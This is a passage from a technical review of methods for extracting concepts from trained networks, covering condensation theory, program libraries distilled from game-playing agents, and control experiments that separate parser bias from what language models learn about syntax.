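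| Arrangement | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with scope {1, 2, 3}, plus one bit per word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored whole, no topic | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic with scope {2, 3}, word 1 stored whole | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything in one block with scope {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the first arrangement reaches the minimum everywhere. The single block has the same total length, 4 bits, so minimising total length alone does not favour a separate topic. Condensation does favour one, because with a single block, someone who asks about one word would have to read the whole block. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) uses the term local relevance for the property that typical questions should need only a small part of the stored information.

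### How far perfect condensations agree

Under Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10, a condensation is perfect when it meets two requirements. First, any single observation in a latent's scope must determine that latent, much as in the redundancy condition. Second, each latent must be independent of every other latent whose scope is not inside its own, given the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. The topic and the three word bits meet both requirements.

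Theorem 5.15 gives an exact correspondence between any two perfect condensations of the same observations. A latent in one model, together with every latent whose scope contains that latent's scope, determines the corresponding set of latents in the other model, and vice versa.

The theorem matches bundles of latents because individual latents need not match. In the word example, one model could store each word's remaining bit as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Another could use 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both models are perfect condensations and contain the topic. Given the topic, each bit determines the other, but without it the two bits are independent. Two extractors could therefore find the same topic while one lists "cat or hammer" as a concept and the other lists "cat or saw".

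Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. Xor data, for example, have no perfect one. Suppose the inputs A and B are independent fair coin flips, and treat A, B and the output as three separate observations. Any two of them are independent, so no non-trivial latent could be determined by both. Since nothing can go into a shared latent, each observation needs its own bit, for a total of 3 bits, although the three observations together contain only 2.

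Yet xor was a natural latent when the two inputs formed a single observation. How a researcher divides the data into observations can therefore determine whether there is a concept for two extractors to agree on. Similarly, the guarantee for the coins is almost empty with single flips but strong with batches of nine. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such batching, for example treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. These theorems don't depend on a programming language, but they assume that both parties have divided the data in the same way.

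### When condensation is imperfect

Real data will rarely allow a perfect score. When the score is imperfect, Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 limits how uncertain one model's latents can be once a set of the other model's latents is known. That set is usually somewhat larger than the exact counterpart, so that it includes information the other model stores in neighbouring concepts. The guarantee weakens as the observations leave more uncertainty about the latents, and as the latents depend on one another in ways their scopes don't account for.

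This limit is useful only if it is small. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes stricter conditions that would make it small. There must be few latents, and they must be nearly independent apart from what they share through broader latents. Each latent must be recoverable from any set of observations that includes more than k of those in its scope, for some chosen number k. Finally, the model must be *well-separated*, meaning that for any two latents, at least one scope contains more than k observations that the other lacks.

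If two models meet all these conditions, their latents should match one to one. If only one model is well-separated, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither is, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat outlines these results without fully stating or proving them.

Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases, where each observation might be the sum of two rolls from different dice. The biases work as latents if each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. If two dice always appeared together, their biases would have the same scope and would count as one concept under the theory.

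The latents in ordinary scenes may not be so well separated. Eisenstat considers one latent for the position and rough shape of a tree, and another for the details of a branch. Separating the two requires recovering the tree's overall shape from points that avoid the branch. This is possible when the tree is much larger than the branch, but not when the branch is a large part of the tree.

Two good models of a random walk can have latents that don't match one to one. At each step, the walk moves up or down by one unit with equal probability. A model of a 1,000-step walk could use the position at step 500 as its broadest latent, because the two halves of the walk are independent given that position. It could then divide each half in the same way, and continue down to single steps. Any choice of cut points satisfies the independence condition exactly, so a second model could start with the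 position at step 480 instead. Predicting the position at step 500 from the position at step 480 gives a typical error of about 4.5 units. Also using the position at step 520 reduces the error to about 3.2 units.

Eisenstat therefore expects a small number of latents from one model to roughly determine each latent in the other. In that case, two extractors could return different lists of concepts without either being wrong.

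### Whether networks and extractors condense well

The agreement theorems apply only if both parties condense the data well. Nobody has yet shown that trained networks or program synthesisers do this, and there are reasons to doubt it. As Demski notes, condensation penalises retrieving information but not computing with it, whereas a network has limited computation. Library learning rewards short programs and a small library, which isn't the same as rewarding a low score on every possible set of questions.

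The theory is also less settled for individual strings, which are closer than probability distributions to what a program synthesiser handles. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, one latent would record the 70% and each bit would have its own latent. On average each bit contains only 0.88 bits of information, but a separate string for it must be at least one bit long. The best description must therefore either omit the 70% or combine bits into groups, which means reading a longer string to answer a question about a single bit.

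Kirchner has tried the score on features from real networks, including GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Kirchner recorded the network's activations at the last word or token of 50,000 short passages, then extracted features in three ways: with a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once; with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most; and with random directions, as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, set its scope to the positions in the passage with which it was correlated, and compared the resulting score with the score for storing every token separately.

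On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement, well ahead of the other methods. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, followed by PCA, though the differences were smaller. PCA did best on a task in which the network saw five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared information in this task was which of 50 words had been repeated. With only four features allowed, each sparse autoencoder feature detected a single word, while PCA divided the vocabulary into broad groups, which conveyed more of this information.

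The ranking of the methods was stable across the settings Kirchner varied, although the exact scores were not. Kirchner concludes that the score reflects how well a method's assumptions fit the shape of the shared information. The score can therefore be used to compare extractors on given data, and the results suggest that no single extractor condenses well everywhere. The experiment did not test whether two methods with good scores find the same concepts. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features and scopes.

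### Whether agreement points to the environment or the agent

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by John Wentworth, is that many different minds will come to use the same concepts because of the world's structure. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect this where natural latents exist. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains what the observations have in common, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to represent it. It also contains the most information that every observation reveals, so a system that must cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. These are intuitive arguments about what training would favour, and the theorems don't prove them.

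Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find human-interpretable features in neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar representations. The interpretable features are weak evidence here because the cited study found them with sparse autoencoders, and they might partly reflect that method. Similar representations in different networks are better evidence, but many networks learn from overlapping collections of human text and images and may have converged on the structure of those collections.

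If two extractors with different primitives both condense some data well and still find the same concept, that is good evidence that the concept didn't come from either set of primitives. Of the two remaining sources, the theorems point first to the environment, because the probabilities of the observations determine the shared latent. In the word example, the topic is the right latent whether or not anyone has trained a network.

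A researcher could instead use the network's activations as the observations, which Demski suggests as one application of condensation. Agreement would then show that the activations encode the concept, but not that the network uses it.

In Kirchner's example, the best description of the data differs from an accurate description of the network. Kirchner trained a small language model on the three-word data, and a linear probe recovered the topic from its activations with perfect accuracy. Deleting the topic from such a model worsens its predictions of the second and third words but not the first, which it predicts before reading any word that could reveal the topic. Kirchner points out that if we define scope by which predictions a concept affects, the topic's scope is {2, 3}. This accurately describes how the model uses the topic, but as a condensation of the data it is the third arrangement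 in the table, which takes more bits than necessary whenever someone asks about the first word together with another.

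## Case studies: program libraries extracted from game-playing agents

Games are convenient for extracting concepts from behaviour because a researcher can record everything an agent observes and does. The agents in these studies are mostly neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A network's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

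Researchers were rewriting policies as programs before anyone extracted libraries from them. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved as much like the network as possible, a process known as *distillation*. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reproduce the programming language used for this search in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. Every program in the language is either a PID controller (a standard engineering device that steers a measured quantity towards a target) or a set of conditions for switching between PID controllers. The search could find the controllers' settings and when to switch between them, but it would have returned PID controllers no matter how the network drove the car.

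### A library from a maze agent

In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) trained one agent to find its way through a maze and two others to play simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. They then used DreamCoder, a library-learning system, to search for programs that imitated the agents' play and to collect the fragments that recurred in them. They interpreted the resulting libraries as evidence of what the agents had learned.

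The maze agent sees a 5 × 5 window of cells and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The programs that imitate it are built from primitives that read the cell at given coordinates, compare its contents with a wall, an empty cell or the goal, and check which way the agent is facing. Programs combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not", and choose between actions with "if". Every primitive started with the same probability, so the prior favoured programs that used few primitives.

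DreamCoder could not find programs for whole games, so Eberhardinger and colleagues cut the recordings into short stretches, each of which could have its own program. They began with stretches of three moves and ran library learning after each round. If the programs had reproduced at least 10% of the stretches exactly, the next round used longer ones. The method eventually imitated stretches of up to about 50 moves, while complete games had as many as 1,000.

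One program reproduces 24 consecutive moves in the maze. It is built from six nested library functions, but it simplifies to three rules:

- If there is a wall directly ahead, turn left.
- If the cell ahead is empty, a cell beside the agent is empty and a certain distant cell is empty, turn left.
- Otherwise, move forward.

There is one exception. When the agent faces the direction labelled 3, the distant cell must contain the goal instead of being empty.

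Eberhardinger and colleagues highlight the cells that the program reads and present them as the agent's decision-making process. The check for a wall is plausible. Taken literally, the exception means that the agent looks for the goal in a distant cell, but only when it faces direction 3. The goal will rarely be in that cell, so the exception mainly stops the program from turning into open side passages when it faces that direction. A more direct condition would require that the distant cell is empty and that the agent is not facing direction 3. The two versions behave differently only if the agent is facing direction 3 and the goal is in that cell.

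The two versions are equally long when written in the original primitives. But the library already contained a function that compares a chosen cell with a chosen object, and the version that mentions the goal can use it, so it takes 10 symbols, compared with 13 for the more direct version. The apparent interest in the goal may therefore come from a function that DreamCoder had named earlier.

Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that their explanations can be wrong because each program covers only part of the agent's play. They consider programs that cover longer stretches more reliable.

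### Three agents and two extractors

The same study includes a second extractor, LibT5. It keeps DreamCoder's library learning but replaces the search with CodeT5, a language model for code that the researchers trained further on 50,000 random programs. Both extractors started from the same primitives. The table shows how many functions each one extracted and which library had the deeper hierarchy, meaning more layers of functions built from earlier ones.

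| Agent | DreamCoder | LibT5 | Deeper hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 27 | DreamCoder |
| Asterix | 4 | 8 | None reported |
| Space Invaders | 15 | 23 | LibT5 |

Within each row, the agent and the starting primitives are the same, and the main difference is how the extractor searches for programs. LibT5 found 1.5 to 2 times as many functions for every agent. Eberhardinger and colleagues think it often wrote the same function in several ways, which added near-duplicates to the library. It also used library functions for tasks that were easier to solve with the original primitives. Because its training programs came from the current library, functions that entered early had more chances to recur. The higher count therefore doesn't seem to mean that LibT5 uncovered more of what the agents had learned.

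Both extractors found the most functions for the maze agent and the fewest for the Asterix agent. However, the rows differ in game, grid size, some primitives and some search settings as well as in agent. For example, LibT5 could propose 100 programs in the maze but 500 in the other two games. The counts therefore don't establish that the maze agent has the richest set of concepts. Eberhardinger and colleagues attribute the short Asterix lists to the difficulty of the game.

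The table also gives only counts, so it doesn't show whether all, some or none of DreamCoder's 17 maze functions are among LibT5's 27. Running the functions from both libraries on the same inputs would show which of them are equivalent.

The study did not include a second agent trained on the same maze, which would help show which parts of the extracted programs come from the agent and which come from the game. It also had no untrained agent, which would show what the extractors produce when the agent has learned nothing. Experiments on syntax use random scores for a similar purpose. Finally, the study never changed the primitives for a given agent.

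In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) extracted logical rules from 1,297 moves by beginner chess players. By one of their two measures, the rules imitated beginners better than random play did. This suggests that the rules captured something about how beginners play, but it doesn't show what rules the same method would extract from randomly played games.

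### The same maze with a different search

In *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) used the maze again, with nearly the same primitives. Their genetic programming method kept a population of 1,000 programs and repeatedly altered and recombined the more successful ones. For library learning, they replaced DreamCoder's method with Stitch.

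A program's score fell with each stretch it failed to imitate and with each symbol it contained. A symbol lowered the score 0.025 times as much as a failed stretch, so 40 extra symbols lowered it as much as one failure. The score works like a two-part description length, except that the researchers chose the relative weight of the two parts by hand.

The new search imitated stretches twice as long as DreamCoder could, although DreamCoder did better on stretches of up to 35 moves. The paper lists the first five functions that Stitch extracted:

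| Function | Meaning |
|---|---|
| fn_0 | Does a given cell contain a given object? |
| fn_1 | If a given condition holds, turn left; otherwise, move forward |
| fn_2 | Does a given cell contain the same thing as the cell ahead? |
| fn_3 | Is there a wall ahead? |
| fn_4 | The cell ahead |

The first function almost certainly comes from the language. The primitive for comparing objects requires a cell as its first argument, and only one primitive returns a cell. Any program that compares objects must therefore use these two primitives together, whichever agent it imitates.

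"Wall ahead" is a better candidate for one of the agent's own concepts. DreamCoder's 24-move program also checks the cell ahead in two of its library functions, and it also ends by choosing between turning left and moving forward. Two different searches and two different library learners thus produced similar fragments. But the maze alone could explain the similarity, because any agent that avoids walking into walls has to respond to the cell ahead.

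Turning left when blocked may be more informative about the agent, since it could have turned right. But the left turns could also reflect the layout of the one maze in which the researchers recorded its play. Recording the agent in a mirror image of that maze would help distinguish these explanations.

Eberhardinger and colleagues also found that the size of the library affected the search. Library learning usually helped on stretches of up to 80 moves but made results worse beyond that. When the researchers didn't limit the number of functions, the search didn't reach 45 moves. They got better results by allowing only five functions, or by allowing only short ones. The number of concepts in such a library therefore depends partly on limits that researchers set to make the search work.

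The 2024 paper gives a stronger version of the earlier warning. It is easy to find a program that chooses the right moves for a short stretch based on the wrong cells. Functions taken from such programs may be useless for longer stretches, which might be why the library eventually became a hindrance. The researchers leave open how to check whether an explanation is correct.

### One extractor, several agents

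Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) made some of the missing comparisons, though with logical rules instead of program libraries. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, they used ILASP, a system that looks for the shortest set of rules that accounts for an agent's recorded actions. They ran it repeatedly as agents trained, and on several agents in the same environment.

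In one environment, two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. The researchers chose the predicates ILASP could use in its rules, such as what a robot is carrying and how far away a requested shelf is. Under one extracted rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is within one cell to the north.

Veronese and colleagues measured how well the rules fit by calculating how often the rules implied the action that the robot took. This *activation rate* rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. ILASP produced rules even when they matched very little of the behaviour, so readable rules alone don't show that an agent has learned something. The rise in the activation rate is better evidence of learning, but the final rules still missed most of the robots' actions, and the measure doesn't penalise rules that also recommend actions the robot didn't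 take.

Most of the improvement came from loading a shelf, which no other actions can replace. The rates for the movement actions stayed almost constant. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot can make the same movement in several ways, such as turning left three times instead of right once.

They then compared the two robots' rules in two ways. The semantic distance between two sets of rules is small if they recommend the same actions in the same situations, and the syntactic distance is small if their conditions are written identically. During training, the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right, but the syntactic distance did not fall significantly, even though both robots had the same extractor, predicates and task. The syntactic measure is strict, since it treats two conditions as different if they differ by a single number, but library learners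 that match programs as written are sensitive to similar differences.

The result was different in another environment, where two agents rewarded for the same goal defended a location against an adversary. The defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. The researchers attribute this to the defenders taking on complementary roles, such as guarding different places. If so, the rules reflect something about each agent that the environment and the extractor don't determine. To be confident of this, one would also need to know how much the rules differ between recordings of the same agent.

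### Changing the space of programs

In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), Wang, Bulitko and colleagues varied which programs an extractor could return. Their agents live in a simulated world, where they eat grass and reproduce. Each agent has a small neural network with eleven inputs, including the agent's age and the amount of grass in each direction, and one output for each of five actions. The agent takes the action with the highest output.

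The researchers distilled 243 of these agents in several ways. A transformer trained on about 450,000 random formulas wrote more accurate formulas on average than a genetic algorithm, even when the genetic algorithm had 45 minutes per agent and the transformer took less than a second. For an agent from a preliminary experiment, the transformer found a formula that picks the largest of four numbers: the grass to the left, above and to the right, and the agent's age. If age is the largest, the agent moves down. The formula matched 509 of the agent's 512 actions on random inputs.

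This is strong evidence about what the network computes, because the formula is short and the inputs covered a wide range of situations. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes it, because "pick the largest" was a primitive in the formula language, whereas the decision trees in the same study split the inputs with a series of yes-or-no tests. However, the network itself picks the largest of its outputs, which is a reason to favour the formula. Looking inside the network could show whether those outputs follow the amounts of grass and the agent's age.

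The choice of agents also affects the results. More than 5.6 million agents lived during the simulations, but the researchers kept only long-lived ones that chose the most energy-rich action at least 75% of the time. Formulas about finding grass would be common in such a group whichever extraction method was used.

In a further experiment, agents used distilled formulas to retrain their own networks and to teach one another. The smallest formula space contained only "move towards the most grass". An extractor limited to this space gives the same description of every agent, so its output contains no information about any of them. Agents that learned from this formula nevertheless seemed to live longer in a small test world, so a formula can be useful to an agent without describing what the agent already does. The benefit disappeared with the full formula space and a larger world, but the experiment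 doesn't show which change was responsible. Wang and colleagues measured the effects on the population but did not compare the formulas that different spaces gave for the same agent.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, varied the form of the programs instead. They had a language model write Python programs to explain an agent's observed behaviour, then weighted the programs using Bayes' rule. They told the model to assume the agent followed a fixed script with a finite number of internal states, even when the researchers knew this was false. They tested three versions of this assumption, from a loose suggestion to a strict template.

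The strict template predicted actions as well as the looser versions did for agents that followed ten handwritten scripts. The intermediate version predicted people's actions best, and the strict template did significantly worse for agents controlled by language models in a household simulator. The best form of program depended on the agent, which is some evidence that a good fit can reveal how an agent is organised. However, the scores measured only how well the programs predicted actions, and they also depend on how well the language model writes each kind of program.

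In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled expert networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. No single type was best for every task. Small networks tended to do best on simple control tasks, and trees on Atari games. The researchers also had to rewrite all the policies as plain step-by-step code before comparing their sizes, because otherwise policies of the same type got similar scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

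The primitives also determine what a program can observe, which can make it behave unlike the network it came from. Verma and colleagues reported that their driving programs transferred to new tracks better than neural networks did. On one unfamiliar track, the program completed its laps, while the networks crashed after an average of 1,608 metres. The program therefore does not accurately describe the network on that track.

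Rajabpour and colleagues argue that much of this advantage came from differences other than the use of programs. When they changed the reward to encourage slower driving, 76% of the networks that had learned the training track also completed the unfamiliar one. In Karel, a grid world, they gave a simple network its own previous action and the same kind of limited observations that programs receive. After training on small grids, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks on a 100 × 100 grid. A network that observed the whole grid scored almost zero on all five.

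None of these studies extracts libraries from the same trained agent using two different sets of primitives and compares the results. Such an experiment should be feasible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes a distillation method whose features and output language are easy to change.

Another option is to let the network supply the primitives. In *Neural DNF-MT* (2025), part of the network turns observations into its own yes-or-no predicates, and the rest is designed so that researchers can translate it into logical rules and back. The researchers edited the rules for a grid world with a door and translated them back into a network, which then, without retraining, solved two altered versions of the task in the fewest possible steps. The rules therefore control what this network does, as expected from its design.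 The meanings of the predicates are less certain, because the researchers worked out definitions afterwards and describe these as only one possible set.

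## Controlled experiments on syntax: random scores and reversed languages

Researchers who study grammar in language models have run the kind of control that the maze study lacked, by giving their extractors input with nothing to find. Most of these experiments were run in 2019 and 2020 on networks that are small by today's standards, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The designs are still useful because they measure the parts of an extractor separately.

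The concepts in these experiments are phrases. A *parse tree* divides a sentence into nested phrases, such as ((old dogs) (chase cats)). A tree is *right-branching* if every split takes one word off the front, as in (we (want (to leave))), and *left-branching* if every split takes one word off the end, as in (((we want) to) leave). English trees tend to branch right. Researchers usually compare extracted trees with the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which linguists have marked the phrases. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of extracted phrases that match marked ones with the share of marked phrases that the extracted tree contains.

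### Turning a network's activity into a tree

These methods compute scores from the network, then use a parsing algorithm to build a tree from the scores. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) scored the gaps between words, giving higher scores where the network represents the words on either side more differently. Their parser splits the sentence at the highest-scoring gap, then does the same within each part until only single words remain. If the three gaps in "old dogs chase cats" score 1, 3 and 2, the first split comes after "dogs", which gives ((old dogs) (chase cats)).

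*Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) scored pairs of words instead. BERT learns by guessing hidden words. The researchers hid one word and recorded BERT's representation at that position, then hid a second word as well and measured how much the representation changed. This change is the second word's impact on the first. Their parser, MART, searches for splits that keep words with a strong impact on each other in the same part.

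Neither method learns from annotated trees. Wu and colleagues saw this as an advantage over probes, which might learn the grammar themselves. But a parser that learns nothing can still be biased toward some trees, which affects the score.

### A parser that cannot build every tree

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) found such a preference in a parser from *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) that several research groups had used. This parser scores words rather than gaps and splits a phrase just before the word with the highest score. That word then comes first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next split of that part always separates it from the words that follow.

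As a result, the parser can't build some trees. Dyer and colleagues give the example ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). The parser splits this sentence before "grow" only if "grow" has the highest score. It must then separate "grow" from "branches leftwards", so it can never form the phrase "grow branches". The parser can build 13 of the 14 possible trees for five words. By the same counting argument, it can build 2,327 of the 4,862 trees for ten words, and the share falls towards zero as sentences get longer.

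The rule also favours right-branching trees. Three words have only two possible trees. The parser returns the right-branching tree if the first or second word has the highest score, and the left-branching tree if the third does. Random scores therefore give the right-branching tree two times out of three.

Dyer and colleagues estimated how much the parser's rightward lean helps on English by simulating trees for the standard test section of the Penn Treebank. Trees drawn uniformly at random from all possible trees scored 18.3 on average. Trees with that lean scored 19.9, and trees with the opposite lean scored 16.8.

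The effect was much larger with scores from a trained network. The researchers used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and has gates controlling how much stored information it discards. They scored each word by how much the network discarded on reading it. The resulting trees scored 47.0 when the parser split before the highest-scoring word and 33.8 when it split after that word. Changing this one rule in the extractor lowered the score by 13.2 points with the same network. Bias may not explain the whole drop, because if the network discards the most information at the first word of a new phrase, splitting after that word also puts the boundary in the wrong place.

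The ordinary LSTM scored almost as well as a version designed to track phrases, which had reached 47.7 with the same parser. That earlier score was therefore weak evidence that the design had helped the network learn syntax.

### Reversing the language

*On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that works with any network and any parser. The test reverses the word order of a language, which turns right-branching trees into left-branching ones but keeps the same phrases. The *branching gap* is the F1 score on the original language minus the score on the reversed one. An extractor that treats both directions equally should have a gap near zero, while one that favors right-branching trees should have a positive gap on English.

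Because a network trained on English hasn't learned reversed English, Li and colleagues trained separate networks for the two word orders, using a million lines of Wikipedia and the treebank's training text. They tested three parsers: MART, Kim and colleagues' gap-based parser Dist, and AttnSpan. AttnSpan, from 2018, uses the network's *attention*, the weights the network assigns to other words when processing a word.

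| Network | Parser | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AttnSpan | 27.81 | 29.60 | −1.79 |
| GPT-2 | AttnSpan | 27.90 | 23.49 | +4.41 |
| BERT | Dist | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| GPT-2 | Dist | 31.09 | 36.29 | −5.20 |
| BERT | MART | 35.82 | 19.52 | +16.30 |
| GPT-2 | MART | 32.39 | 21.99 | +10.40 |
| None | Always branch right | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 |

BERT with MART had the highest English score of the six combinations, but always branching right, without using the network at all, scores equally well. MART did more than branch right, because that alone would have scored only 10.40 on reversed English. Still, someone who saw only the English results could easily have credited BERT with knowledge that came from the parser.

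### Replacing one part at a time

A branching gap could come from the parser, from the type of information it receives, or from what the network has learned. Li and colleagues tested these possibilities in turn.

They began by giving each parser random numbers instead of scores from a network. Any gap must then come from the parser.

| Parser with random scores | English F1 | English gap | Chinese gap | German gap |
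|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnSpan | 21.37 | −0.08 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Dist | 18.30 | +0.03 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| MART | 26.11 | +10.70 | +10.39 | −8.12 |
| Random trees | 18.31 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.01 |
| Always branch right | 35.82 | +25.42 | +11.66 | −8.55 |

MART has a large gap in all three languages. The gap is negative in German because the German trees in the test tend to branch left, while MART still leans right. Li and colleagues also tested the parser that Dyer and colleagues had criticised and found a gap of 3.22 on English, close to the 3.1-point difference between right-leaning and left-leaning trees in the earlier simulation.

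MART leans this way because, when it splits a phrase at a word, it groups that word with everything after it. Wu and colleagues had added this preference to make their comparison with earlier parsers fair, and they reported that removing it lowered BERT's English score by only 0.9 points. That drop is much smaller than the gap of 10.70, but the two numbers measure different things. Wu and colleagues used a BERT trained on 3.3 billion tokens, whose scores may have constrained the parser tightly, whereas random scores constrain it as little as possible. It would help to know how MART without the added preference performs on random scores and on reversed English.

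Next, Li and colleagues tested the *features*, the type of information that the extractor takes from a network. They filled the features with random values and passed them to Dist, which has almost no gap of its own. Random hidden representations and random BERT-style attention produced almost no gap. Random GPT-2-style attention produced a gap of 7.27, scoring 20.44 on English and 13.17 on reversed English.

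The difference is that GPT-2 reads from left to right, so each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. Near the start of a sentence, attention is spread over one or two words, and neighbouring words can have very different patterns. Later, attention is spread over more words, and neighbouring patterns differ less. Dist splits at the largest differences first, so it tends to split words off the front of the sentence. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The left-to-right restriction is part of the network, so this gap doesn't come purely from the extractor. But an untrained GPT-2 would have the same restriction, so the gap doesn't show that the network has learned any grammar.

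Finally, Li and colleagues applied Dist to the hidden representations of trained networks, because Dist had shown no bias with random input. BERT scored 24.93 on English and 25.23 on reversed English, between six and seven points above the 18.31 and 18.37 for random trees. GPT-2 scored 23.85 and 26.09, and an LSTM scored 28.72 and 26.22. For both of these models, the gap between English and reversed English is only slightly larger than the variation of about 1.5 points between GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points.

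This is good evidence that the networks' representations contain some information about phrases. Showing that the networks use that information to predict words would require an intervention. The size of the effect also depends on training. Kim and colleagues extracted trees from the published version of BERT, which had seen far more text, and reached an F1 of 32.4 with the same unbiased type of parser. Random trees scored 18.1 in their test, which averaged F1 over sentences rather than computing it over the whole test set.

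### Why the gaps do not add up

The effects of the parts don't simply add up, so we can't conclude that the parser causes 10.70 of the 16.30 points in BERT's gap with MART, or about two thirds. BERT's own gap was −0.30 when Li and colleagues tested it with unbiased parts, which leaves about six points unexplained.

GPT-2 with Dist is a clearer case. Its scores in the full test differ from those based on hidden representations, so the full test presumably used attention. The separate gaps were +0.03 for the parser, +7.27 for left-to-right attention and −2.24 for the trained network. These add up to about +5, but the actual gap was −5.20.

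A parser's preference matters most when the scores don't determine where to split. Suppose a parser branches right only when scores are tied. If all the scores are equal, it always branches right and has a large gap on English, but it has no gap if the scores identify every phrase correctly. A slight bias in the scores may also combine with a slight bias in the parser to change a split that neither would have changed alone.

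A better way to measure what the network adds is to keep the parser fixed and compare real scores with random ones. Using BERT's scores raised MART's result from 26.11 to 35.82 on English, a gain of 9.71 points, and from 15.41 to 19.52 on reversed English, a gain of 4.11. Comparing BERT with random trees instead would give a gain of 17.51 points on English, but that figure would include the effect of the parser's bias. The gain of 9.71 applies only to this parser, since another might make better or worse use of the same scores.

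### Biases that reversal does not reveal

With random scores, AttnSpan had almost no branching gap, but it still scored 21.37 on English, about three points more than random trees. It also scored higher than random trees in Chinese and German. The parser must therefore favour some property of real parse trees that doesn't change when word order is reversed.

Li and colleagues suggest that AttnSpan favours balanced trees, which divide each phrase into parts of similar length. The mirror image of a balanced tree is also balanced, so this preference would help equally with original and reversed languages. However, Kim and colleagues found that balanced trees scored only 18.5 on English, while random trees scored 18.1. The tests averaged F1 differently, but the comparison suggests that balance alone may not explain AttnSpan's advantage. It might prefer phrases of certain lengths, for example.

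The random-score test detects the bias, whatever its cause, but the reversal test does not. BERT with AttnSpan scored 9.50 points higher than random trees, but only 6.44 points higher than AttnSpan with random scores. The 6.44-point difference is the fairer estimate of what BERT contributed.

For a similar test of library learning, an untrained agent would be a better control than completely random moves, because its moves would still reflect the game's structure. A parser returns a tree whatever scores it receives, but random moves may contain so little repetition that a library learner would extract almost no functions. A nearly empty library would not show which functions the extractor tends to produce when behaviour has some structure.

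### Adding a bias on purpose

Kim and colleagues took the opposite approach. They started with an unbiased parser and added a preference for right-branching trees, so that they could see what it changed. If a sentence has m gaps with scores d₁ to dₘ, the adjusted score of gap i is

dᵢ + λ × (average score) × (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

The added amount is largest at the first gap and falls steadily to zero at the last, which makes the parser more likely to split near the front. Setting λ = 0 adds no bias, and a large enough λ makes every tree right-branching. The researchers used λ = 1.5.

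| Source of the tree | Without added bias | With added bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base version) | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2 (base version) | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| XLNet (base version) | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| Random trees | 18.1 | – |
| Always branch right | 39.4 | – |

The bias raised the score of XLNet, another language model from 2019, by 8.2 points to 48.3, so the network doesn't account for all of that score. The network did contribute something that the bias could not, because always branching right scores 8.9 points lower than the two together.

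Results by phrase type help separate the extractor's contribution from the network's. With XLNet, the bias raised the share of subordinate clauses that the parser found from 35% to 62%, and of verb phrases from 26% to 50%. Always branching right finds 68% and 71% of these, so the extractor probably supplied most of the improvement. The share of noun phrases found fell slightly, from 56% to 53%. Always branching right finds only 24% of noun phrases, so the network must have supplied much of the information about them.

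Kim and colleagues also tested XLNet with random weights. It scored about 20, slightly above random trees and far below the trained version. This comparison somewhat favours the trained network, because they used annotated sentences to choose its best layer and distance measure but averaged the random network's results over the different measures.

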